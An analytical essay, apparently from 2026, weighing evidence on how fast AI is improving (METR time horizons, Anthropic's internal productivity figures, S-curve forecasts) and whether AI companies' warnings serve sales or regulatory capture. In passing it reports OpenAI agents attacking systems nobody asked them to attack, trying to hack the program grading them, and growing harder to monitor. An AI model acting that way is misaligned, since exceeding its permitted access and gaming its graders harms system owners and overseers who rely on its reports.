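METR's trend covers work that a program can grade. Companies can train models on such work by reinforcement learning, which has a model try many approaches and rewards the ones that succeed. Such training is harder where success is vague or takes years to confirm, as it does for a new research direction. Epoch AI, a research group, found faster progress on three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that the speed-up might not extend to work that is harder to check.

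METR's November tests support that warning. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the same month, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported that none of six recent models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on tasks from Epoch's own work.

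In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google had published on AI's performance on real work inside the companies. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from the trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's observed horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than such extrapolations would predict.

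The comparison has weaknesses. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from a different index of AI ability, because METR had not measured them directly. He also discusses the possibility that some of the internal tasks were impossible. If one in five were, no model could succeed more than 80% of the time. Even so, the gap is too large to treat "a 40-hour horizon" as meaning "can reliably do a week of an employee's work".

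Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that nobody can say whether AI capability grows exponentially without a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree is on a thermometer, and that no such scale exists. In METR's formula, a model's time horizon grows exponentially if its ability rises by the same amount every month. The same results therefore form an exponential curve when plotted in hours and a straight line when plotted as ability.

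Suppose a task consists of many steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. If it gets 99.5% right, it has the same chance of finishing a task of 138 steps, so an improvement of half a percentage point doubles the length of task it can finish half the time.

The doubling in task length still matters to people deciding how much work to hand over to AI, and to governments worried about what AI agents could do unsupervised. But exponential growth in task length doesn't imply that models are becoming exponentially more intelligent.

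### Anthropic's internal figures

Anthropic counted lines of code and found that Claude writes more than 80% of what the company merges, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure is probably a little low, since Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's code and automatic tools write some of the other lines. But it doesn't measure Claude's share of the work, because engineers still decide what to build, direct Claude and review what it writes. A share also can't grow exponentially for long, because it can't exceed 100%. The same limit applies to two public benchmarks Anthropic cites, where models' scores went from low to nearly perfect within about two years.

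The amount of code merged per engineer has no such ceiling. It stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, and climbed faster in 2026, to eight times the 2024 level. This looks like the arrival of a new tool, and a few quarters of growth are too few to tell an exponential trend from a one-time jump. Anthropic is also inconsistent about the baseline. Its introduction compares the present with 2021–2025, while its main text compares it with 2024. Output was already rising in 2025, so the two comparisons should give different multiples.

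Some of the additional code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But if Anthropic would never have spent four years of an engineer's time on those errors, fixing them was worth less to it than that time.

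Anthropic also reported that Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged what counted as success, and the mix of tasks changed over time.

The most dramatic figure comes from a fixed optimisation test. Anthropic gives Claude the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

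This is good evidence that Claude has become much better at a task with a clear score, because each model took the same test. But the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was. Anthropic warns in a footnote against reading it as a speed-up in real AI training, and recommends comparing models with each other instead. It gives no figure for how far a skilled person would get in a week.

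In another experiment, a group of Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment, though people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Anthropic acknowledged that the method didn't transfer cleanly to its full-scale models.

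#### Choosing the next research step

Anthropic knows that choosing goals is Claude's main weakness, and it has tested Claude's research judgement. It searched records of real research sessions and found 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the work up to each of those moments and asked what the model would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the researcher or the model had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, had the better idea 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did 64% of the time in April 2026.

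Anthropic selected those moments because the researcher had made a poor choice, which was easier for the models to improve on. In a footnote, it reported the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions beat the researcher's choice only about 20% of the time.

How Claude would do against researchers in general depends on how often they go wrong. If half of all moments were detours, Mythos Preview would win about 42% of the time, halfway between its 64% win rate at detours and its 20% win rate at other moments. It would win more than half the time only if detours made up more than two thirds of all moments, and Anthropic's staff presumably go wrong less often than that.

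The rise from 51% to 64% is still useful because both models were tested on the same 129 moments. But with so few moments, chance alone could move the 64% by about eight points in either direction. Anthropic fairly calls the result "an early signal".

### From more output to faster progress

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much on the same kinds of projects with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, and cited METR's research on how developers overestimate the help they get from AI.

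In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI makes experienced developers faster. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when they could use it, though they had expected AI to cut their time by 24% and believed afterwards that it had cut it by 20%.

That trial used AI tools from early 2025, and METR later repeated the experiment with newer ones. In February 2026 it reported that AI cut task time by 18% for developers from the original trial and by 4% for new recruits, though neither result ruled out zero effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger. Some developers had refused to take part, or had held back certain tasks, because they didn't want to work without AI. The experiment therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that AI helped most.

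These trials show that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower. They don't show that Anthropic's employees are wrong about Mythos Preview, which is a far stronger model. The developers in the 2025 trial were off by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their gain by as much, the true gain would be 2.7 times rather than 4, which would still be large.

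Even a correct figure for each person's output would overstate how much faster the company's research moves. By Amdahl's law, if a share p of the work runs s times as fast, the whole runs 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work of building a model run eight times as fast. That part now takes 10% of the original total time and the rest still takes 20%, so the whole takes 30% and runs about 3.3 times as fast.

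| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share runs 8 times as fast | Overall limit if that share takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 80% | 3.3 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 5.9 times | 20 times |

Nobody outside Anthropic knows which row is closest to the truth, and Claude's share of the code isn't enough to tell. One limit Anthropic has already run into is that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

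The more directly a figure measures progress, the smaller it is. Anthropic reported eight times as much code and, by its employees' own estimates, four times as much output. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's review inside the company in November put Anthropic's overall progress at about twice the historical rate. This pattern is expected under Amdahl's law, because speeding up one part of a process speeds up the whole by less.

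It also weakens Anthropic's claim that its evidence "still implies compounding acceleration" even if people must keep setting research directions. If setting directions is 5% of the work, AI could make research up to 20 times as fast. That would be an enormous change, but the pace would then stay at the new level. For the acceleration to keep compounding, the share of work that only people can do would have to keep shrinking, so Claude would have to get better at judgement.

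### Is it an S-curve?

Anthropic's main reason for doubting that its trends will level off is that it has "not yet seen that curve bend". This is weak evidence, since the early part of an S-curve would look the same.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argued that growth had already stopped speeding up. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025, and dated the turning point to 6 June 2025. Their curve had a much smaller average squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340. But they measured errors in task length, whereas METR uses the logarithm of task length, so the few longest horizons dominate their fit. A curve can be wrong by a factor of ten about early models with almost no effect on the average error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

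Newer models soon exceeded that curve. An S-curve of this type levels off at twice its height at the turning point. GPT-5 came out two months after the turning point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling should be no higher than about four and a half hours. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart. In early March, after correcting a calculation error, it put that model's horizon at about 12 hours. Even the low end of the corrected estimate, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling, though METR had by then revised its tasks.

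Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which progress is the product of several S-curves. Basic language models improved quickly as companies scaled them up, then began to level off. From late 2024, companies trained models to reason step by step, which started a new S-curve that multiplied the abilities the models already had. Ge and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version of their model, growth stays roughly exponential until the last curve levels off. Growth then stops unless there are new breakthroughs.

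Ge and colleagues estimated that the turning point for reasoning would come in June 2026, and that their forecast would diverge from METR's exponential from about July. METR's November results count against those dates, because horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months. The results don't refute the general idea, since companies may have found another breakthrough, or reasoning may have had more room to improve than the early data indicated. Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and presented their model only as an alternative worth taking seriously.

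METR objects to fitting S-curves because tiny differences in the early data can produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason not to trust any particular date for a slowdown, but it also means the data can't rule out a slowdown next year.

There are more specific reasons to expect a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on METR's January update, attributes the recent pace to a rapid increase in spending on reinforcement learning. A company can quickly raise this spending from a small share of its computing budget to a large one, but only once. The post therefore predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, said shortages of data and computing power were obstacles to recursive self-improvement, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

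### Useful tools or something more?

Giansiracusa, the mathematician who doubted Anthropic's call to slow down, also doubted its evidence, telling Scientific American that more AI-written code shows that the technology is helpful, not that it is "a great leap". That is a fair reading of the code figures but a less convincing one of METR's results, which don't depend on how much code anyone writes. In those results, AI went from 4-minute tasks to 12-hour ones in three years, which makes it a different kind of tool even if the 12 hours could really be 5.

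In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Newport makes the stronger claim that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far too capable for people to control. He writes that nobody knows how to build it or whether it is possible, that it would take many technical innovations, and that scaling up language models "won't be nearly enough". In his view, the companies avoid discussing the technical details by appealing to the idea that AI will find the missing innovations by itself.

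METR's trend measures how fast AI is progressing, so it can't settle Newport's claim about where that progress will end. Task lengths could keep doubling for two more years and then stop growing well short of superintelligence. But Newport's claim is also hard to test, because his essay doesn't name the missing innovations. Anthropic concedes part of his point, writing that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's methods can produce the judgement to choose good research problems.

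METR's new tasks may eventually help decide between them. In November, its researchers did not find any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. If they start using such evaluations in their own work, it will be harder to argue that AI can only carry out research that people have planned.

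## Would the companies gain from sounding alarmed?

The companies' figures leave plenty of room for doubt, so many readers judge the warnings by who profits from them. Anthropic had a lot at stake in 2026. It published *When AI builds itself* days after filing to sell shares, when investors valued it at close to $1 trillion. By November they valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Krudy's *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026).

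Anthropic's share sale raised $81 billion, the most on record for a company's first public offering (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic had expected a price of $70 to $78 a share and got $83. The company itself sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares, according to its pricing announcement (Anthropic, 2026), so each extra dollar on the price brought it nearly $1 billion. A warning would therefore have earned Anthropic a lot of money if it made investors slightly keener and lost it a lot if it frightened them, but it is much harder to tell which happened.

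### Danger as a sales pitch

Critics have made this argument about social media as well as AI. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* recounts the journalist Joseph Bernstein's argument that alarm about disinformation on Facebook supported the company's sales pitch. If posts on Facebook could decide the Brexit vote, an advertiser might expect them to sell almost anything. Vinsel's term "criti-hype" describes the same pattern. Brian Merchant later applied the idea to OpenAI in the Los Angeles Times, arguing that a company selling "fearsome power" needn't worry about scaring customers off.

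The argument became popular again in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and added that this was "not a marketing stunt". In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, replied that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". Richard Seymour made a similar case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that the companies' warnings fit a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

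Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Investors and customers pay more for a more powerful technology.
2. A warning that AI could end civilisation convinces them that it is very powerful.
3. The company gains more from this than it loses through fear, public hostility and regulation.
4. So the company profits from the warning.

The companies could benefit from the warnings even if the people giving them are sincere. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon believes the warning, or that Evan Hubinger does. Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Serazio calls such statements part of the sell, "intentional or not". This argument is about the effect of the warnings and leaves open whether they are true. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) write that the bosses may be trying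 to fool everyone and that AI may also kill everyone.

Seymour argues separately that the danger is a fantasy. He writes that a language model is a fixed function with no more goals of its own than a thermostat. In his account, researchers describe its behaviour as if it had goals, and in the extinction story those goals become real causes that can produce further goals, such as self-preservation. He may be right about what goes on inside a model, but that doesn't show that the model is safe. A thermostat has no goals, but a faulty one can still burn a house down. OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, and the owners of those systems had the same problem whether or not the agents had goals in Seymour's sense.

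#### Why an unlikely catastrophe could raise a share price

AI companies could plausibly gain from sounding alarmed, especially young ones whose value depends on what they might do later. The venture capital firms that fund such companies expect many of their investments to fail and a few to bring enormous returns. Jacobin's *Don't Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025) calls hype a structural part of this economy rather than merely a by-product.

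Here is an example with made-up numbers. An investor gives a company a 3% chance of building AI that does most of the world's work, in which case the company would be worth $30 trillion. Otherwise it would be worth $300 billion. The investor should value the company at about $1.2 trillion. If a warning raises the 3% to 4%, the valuation goes up by a quarter, to about $1.5 trillion. But if the same warning also convinces the investor that there is a one-in-four chance governments would block such AI, the chance of the big payoff falls back to 3% and the gain disappears.

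So the third premise could easily fail. Whether it does depends on what investors conclude from a warning about power, and also about control.

#### Which dangers sell?

Most industries play down the dangers of their products. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts the AI companies with the tobacco industry, which met evidence of harm by asking for more research, and with nuclear power companies, which have always played down the risk of disaster. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport argues that the AI companies' behaviour is absurd by imagining Ford publishing a slick paper which warns that its own pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and says it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. Hardly anyone would buy such a truck, so his example also shows why alarm is an odd way to sell a product.

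Some of AI's dangers are also useful abilities. A model that can find thousands of security holes is dangerous in the wrong hands but valuable to a company that wants to fix its software, so Anthropic's announcements about Claude Mythos Preview could have worked as both a warning and an advertisement. Other dangers are defects. A business that wants AI to answer its emails would worry if it heard that OpenAI's agents tried to hack the program grading them, or that OpenAI is finding it harder to monitor its models.

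The 2026 posts describe both what the models can do and how they disobey, and Pachocki's essay is mostly about problems of control. Warnings meant mainly as a sales pitch should stress the models' abilities and leave out the disobedience, so this counts against the pitch as a full explanation. A critic could answer that admitting defects makes a company look careful, and that Anthropic has sold itself as the careful one. That's reasonable, but it describes a different pitch, in which customers pay for caution rather than fearsome power.

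The companies' advertisements seem to rely on more ordinary appeals than fear. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. In his examples, AI organises a book club, writes a child's fan letter and helps with a eulogy. If fear sold the product to ordinary customers, the companies would probably use it in such expensive advertisements. Investors and large businesses are different audiences, though, and those businesses buy most of their AI without relying on commercials.

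#### Does the timing fit?

The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points out that companies such as Anthropic warn about AI and then raise tens of billions of dollars. That is true, but these companies are nearly always raising money. If a company has a big funding event every four months, and critics count any warning within a month before or after one as suspicious, they would count about half of its warnings even if it timed them at random.

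Reassuring essays can come at convenient moments too. Altman published *The Intelligence Age*, which didn't mention extinction, on 23 September 2024, nine days before OpenAI closed a $6.6 billion funding round. If the warnings were a sales pitch, we would expect companies to sound more alarmed when they need more money, but *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* found that Altman sounded less alarmed as OpenAI grew. It concludes that if AI companies ever needed fear to attract investors and engineers, they no longer did by the end of 2024.

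Anthropic's timing fits the charge better, since the June post came so soon after its filing. But Amodei also published a long warning in January, before the filing, and another on 30 November, 11 days after trading in the shares began. The November essay shows that the warnings weren't just a campaign for the share sale, but it doesn't disprove the charge, because a listed company still has an interest in its share price.

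### What happened when the companies warned?

Share prices are the closest thing to a direct test, but there are only a few useful observations. Chipmakers' shares fell around the world on Monday 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei called for slower progress and Altman agreed. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, lost $176.6 billion in value, according to 郑 (2026), *"AI减速论"砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's reporting, also covers the losses in Asia.

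| Company or index | Business | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Large investor in OpenAI | −10% |
| ASML | Machines for making chips | −7.3% |
| SK Hynix | Memory chips | More than −6% |
| Micron | Memory chips | −5.3% |
| Broadcom | Chips | −4.8% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −3.4% |
| Nasdaq | Index with many technology companies | −0.6% |

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that alarm raises the value of everything connected to AI. SoftBank's fall is especially interesting because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares at the time. SoftBank's shares were one of the few ways to trade on OpenAI's prospects, though an imperfect one, since SoftBank owns many other things.

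The reaction doesn't show the effect of alarm alone, however, because Amodei's essay also proposed a slowdown, which would directly reduce demand for chips. A strategist at Barclays said investors were asking whether spending on AI would fall or grow more slowly for the sake of safety. Nvidia had already lost about 5% over the previous four trading days, during which Coxon resigned. The loss wasn't huge by Nvidia's standards, either. An ordinary business forecast had moved its shares much further on 27 August, when it gained $441.5 billion after predicting revenue growth of about 70%.

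Roytburg (2026) reports in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that shares in Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent company) rose, and that investors were starting to favour companies that could profit by spending less on AI. A slowdown could therefore be good business for some of the companies that take part, which matters for the argument about regulation below.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, however, that Anthropic's shares jumped after Amodei announced on 30 November that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. This is what one would expect if the warnings were a sales pitch, but also if investors thought a short delay would cost little and might prevent an expensive accident. One day's trading can't show which explanation is right.

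Anthropic's share sale offers weaker evidence. The company warned buyers of possible "catastrophic existential risks to humanity", according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic prepares for potential $2 trillion IPO valuation*. Its filing devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Jay Ritter, who studies share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a great many risks. Investors who lose money can sue over a risk the company left out, so companies have a legal reason to include them.

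Investors paid more than the expected price anyway, so the warnings evidently didn't deter enough of them to matter. That doesn't mean the warnings attracted them. AFP's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) reports that sales were growing rapidly, which is a good reason to buy shares. Will Hobbs of the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, an investor who found the valuation "too rich", also gave ordinary reasons. He told Krudy that nobody knew how large the market was or how well Anthropic could keep competitors out of it.

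There is even less evidence about how warnings affect customers. An experiment could test this by offering the same AI product to two randomly chosen groups of buyers, showing only one group a warning from its maker, and comparing what they would pay. No such experiment seems to have been published, so claims that warnings attract customers or drive them away are mostly guesses.

#### Companies that got rich without it

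Most big technology firms don't talk about extinction. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about AI and compared it to a microwave oven. In the two years after ChatGPT's release, Nvidia's value grew about eightfold, to $3.4 trillion. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* asks why more technology bosses don't join in if talk of extinction serves their interests.

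Nvidia is an imperfect comparison because it already sold a very profitable product, while Anthropic and OpenAI were asking investors to pay for things that didn't exist yet. The better evidence is that Altman and Amodei themselves became more cheerful in 2024. Together, these facts make it unlikely that companies need to sound alarmed to sell AI, though doing so may have helped one or two of them stand out.

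Sounding alarmed can also harm a company in ways that advertising doesn't. Marcus suggests in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that grand claims about AI were "perhaps in part" the reason Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, became more aggressive towards Anthropic. Amodei had resisted the use of the company's models for mass surveillance and for drones that attack without a person's involvement. Marcus argues that a government will be less willing to accept a company's refusal if it has been told that the technology is the most important in history. AFP reports that Anthropic listed its conflict with the Trump administration among the risks to investors.

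### Rules that suit the companies

A company may also want to cause alarm because alarm leads to rules. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in his essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* that people were right to fear powerful AI systems that nobody fully understood. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was to blame for a rush of state laws that was hurting startups.

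People on both the American left and right have made this charge. Critics on the left popularised the suspicion that talk of extinction serves the industry, and by late 2024 the Republicans Ted Cruz and JD Vance were using versions of it. The conservative commentary *Only a few people win from AI hysteria*, in the Daily Wire, objects to Coxon's calls for regulation on similar grounds. Alexander calls regulatory capture the most popular cynical explanation.

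Sacks's argument needs these steps:

1. Safety rules cost money and time, and small firms find these harder to spare.
2. Alarm makes such rules more likely.
3. The largest companies gain more from weaker competition than the rules cost them.
4. So the largest companies gain from raising the alarm.

The first step is often true. Suppose independent testing costs $10 million per model. Testing would add 0.2% to the costs of a developer that spends $5 billion on training, but 10% to the costs of one that spends $100 million.

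How much this matters depends on who has to take the test. Under Amodei's June proposal, startups that build apps on someone else's model or train models below the computing threshold would pay nothing directly. The burden relative to size would be heaviest for a challenger that had just become able to train one large model. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would also be unable to take a model back if a later test reveals a problem.

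Some of the rules would hurt Anthropic more than its challengers, and leading companies don't normally ask for rules that hold them back. The company with the most capable model is usually the first to reach a new danger level, so it would be the first to have a release blocked. If Anthropic had to wait three months at such a level while a rival below it carried on, the rival would be three months closer to catching up.

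But the companies might ask the government to slow all of them down. Under Amodei's pacing plan, the frontier companies would agree to limit the rate of progress. Competition law normally stops rivals from agreeing to develop their products more slowly, because such deals can save companies money at their customers' expense. The rise in Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet shares on 14 September suggests that investors expected such savings. The risk of companies profiting this way seems more serious than the burden on startups, and exempting small firms wouldn't remove it. A joint slowdown could make the world safer and the companies richer, so the profits alone can't show which of these the companies wanted.

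#### Do the critics agree on what the companies want?

Kayser-Bril argues almost the opposite of what Sacks does, that alarm about extinction helped the industry escape regulation. In 2023 the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which was then aimed at documented problems such as discrimination. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the companies' warning about extinction and praised their voluntary rules in the United States. According to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the Act a few months later.

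He describes a sequence of events but offers no direct evidence that the warnings caused the change. European politicians may also have worried about falling behind in AI. Still, his account and Sacks's can both be partly right if they concern different rules. A company could welcome tests for hypothetical dangers, which it is well equipped to pass, and dislike rules on discrimination that apply to the products it already sells. But if critics treat strong rules as proof that the industry captured regulators and weak rules as proof that it evaded regulation, no evidence could count against the charge.

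### Bills and donations

A company's position on a specific bill is a better guide than its general statements, because the company has to say which obligations it will accept. Anthropic and OpenAI took different positions on four important measures.

| Measure | Main effect | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Safety duties and liability for developers of the costliest models | Asked for weaker enforcement, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it |
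| California SB 53 (2025, passed) | Published safety plans and reports of serious incidents | Endorsed it | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European schemes instead |
| New York RAISE Act (2025, passed) | Duties similar to those in SB 53 | Criticised an earlier version, then supported the law | Supported the final version |
| Proposed ban on state AI laws (Congress, 2025, dropped) | No state regulation of AI for up to ten years | Opposed it | Had asked for federal relief from state laws |

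OpenAI's record doesn't look like regulatory capture. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models, but a year later OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, the first serious attempt at binding safety rules in an American state. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* concludes from this that most of the industry doesn't want regulation, whatever it has said to the contrary. A company seeking rules that crush its rivals would have lobbied for SB 1047, which applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI's behaviour in 2024 better fits the view that its general calls for regulation were empty talk.

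Anthropic's positions are closer to its warnings. This supports the view that it means what it says, but a company seeking regulatory capture would support such bills too. Some details count slightly against Sacks's theory. When Amodei answered Sacks in October 2025, he pointed to SB 53's exemption for smaller companies and said that hurting startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. Clark had complained about an earlier version of the RAISE Act partly because its fines might threaten smaller companies. But exempting smaller companies does Anthropic little harm, because a company with revenue under $500 million, small enough to qualify, isn't much of a threat to one worth $1 trillion.

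The industry is also divided in its political donations. Leading the Future, a fund that supports candidates who prefer light national rules to state ones, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

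In that election cycle, one company that had issued warnings gave money to promote safety laws, while the president of another gave money to defeat a politician who had written one. That makes a single industry plot seem unlikely. The donations also show that after calling for regulation, a company or its leaders may fund either side, so Altman's agreement in September 2026 to "pace the frontier" should be checked against what OpenAI does about the next bill.

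Capture also requires some influence over the people who write and enforce the rules. Anthropic had little influence in Washington when Sacks made his accusation, which itself came from the White House. This doesn't refute the theory, since a company may try for capture and fail, or hope for a friendlier government later. But if Anthropic was trying to become one of a few politically favoured firms, it chose a poor strategy.

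Anthropic's response to future bills could make the charge much stronger. If the capture theory is right, Anthropic will support thresholds set just below its challengers' newest models, licences that only a few firms could get, and tighter restrictions on open-weight models than tests of their dangers justify. It will also lose enthusiasm for rules that restrict it more than its rivals. If Anthropic instead keeps supporting rules under which its own releases can be blocked first, the theory will be much less plausible.

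### Authority without lying

Some scholars of technology think the argument about motives misses how the warnings work. They argue that people who describe the future convincingly gain authority over it, even without meaning to or planning to boost share prices or harm rivals.

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, closely compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. The two men lead rival companies and write very differently, but Barkett finds the same four moves in both:

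- The author denies being a prophet and then makes prophecies.
- The author presents human-level AI as the natural next stage of history.
- The author admits to real risks, but inside a story that is hopeful overall.
- The author makes the company seem essential to a good outcome without presenting it as a business.

Barkett argues that rivals have good reason to sound different from each other, so the similarity between their essays probably comes partly from the position they share. The essays don't raise the possibility of slower development, or of development led by somebody else. Barkett accepts that such an essay may also reassure investors and manage the risk of regulation, but thinks its more basic function is to establish who has the right to speak for humanity about AI.

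Belsunces Gonçalves extends the idea to venture capitalists. By funding AI projects that claim to safeguard humanity's future, they can present an extremely risky bet as an ethical duty, and themselves as responsible for our long-term survival. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan describes the companies as humanity's "reluctant guardians", a role he argues conveniently requires huge investment, little regulation and a small number of people in charge. He adds that forecasters have placed human-level AI a couple of decades away since the mid-20th century, which is close enough to justify investment and far enough off to delay accountability.

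This is in some ways the most convincing form of the charge, because it doesn't depend on a secret motive. A company that knows more than anyone else about a dangerous technology will influence what people do about it, especially if it's also the only source for much of the evidence, as Anthropic is for its internal figures. Amodei's January essay fits Barkett's first move quite well, since Amodei says he isn't making a forecast and then makes one.

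The evidence for this theory is thin, because Barkett studied only two documents and acknowledges that imitation or shared market pressures could explain part of the resemblance. His analysis of how the texts are built also can't show whether readers believe them. Both essays are optimistic, and if hopeful essays confer as much authority as alarming ones, then authority can't explain why a company would choose to sound alarmed.

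Another problem with O'Sullivan's claim that the authority comes first and the forecast serves it is that, by his own account, the forecast may still come true. He describes how forecasts can make themselves true, as money and talented researchers move towards whatever the companies say is coming. This is a good reason to reject the word "inevitable", since people could have made different decisions. But it is no reason to expect less capable AI or a smaller danger, because the money has been spent.

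Statements from 2026 allow a rough test of the authority argument. If the companies' forecasts serve to keep decisions in their own hands, the companies should keep treating rapid development as unavoidable and themselves as the right ones to oversee it. Amodei did roughly this in January when he called a substantial slowdown untenable. OpenAI still does it to some extent, since Pachocki wrote that the company was pursuing recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier.

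Amodei's later essays fit this explanation less well. In September he said companies could and should slow down, and according to Samrat X and Sharma, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all supported him. By the end of November, he was asking for testing by government agencies or organisations they license and, in a passage Ortutay quotes, for laws "blocking the training or deployment" of models whose safety hasn't kept up with their capabilities. These measures would give outsiders some of the authority that O'Sullivan says the companies want to keep, and they go far beyond minimal regulation.

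However, proposing rules is easy, and the company that drafts them influences what they measure. Barkett asks which outside institutions could challenge the companies' account of the future. Evaluators with employee-like access could be one, if they can publish findings that Anthropic dislikes. An agency that can stop a release the company wants would be another.

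## Did the warners believe this before they had a stake, and do people without one agree?

If company leaders had invented the danger to sell AI or win favourable rules, we would expect them to have started warning about it only once they had something to sell, and experts with nothing to sell to be less worried. But Alexander writes that the leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had AI companies, and that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside. Both claims are largely right, but they go further than his evidence.

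### What the leaders said early on

In October 2013, two years before OpenAI was founded and more than seven before Anthropic, Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. That month he joined a long debate on strategy at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to keep very capable AI under control. His main opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's researchers. MIRI published a summary the following January (MIRI, 2014).

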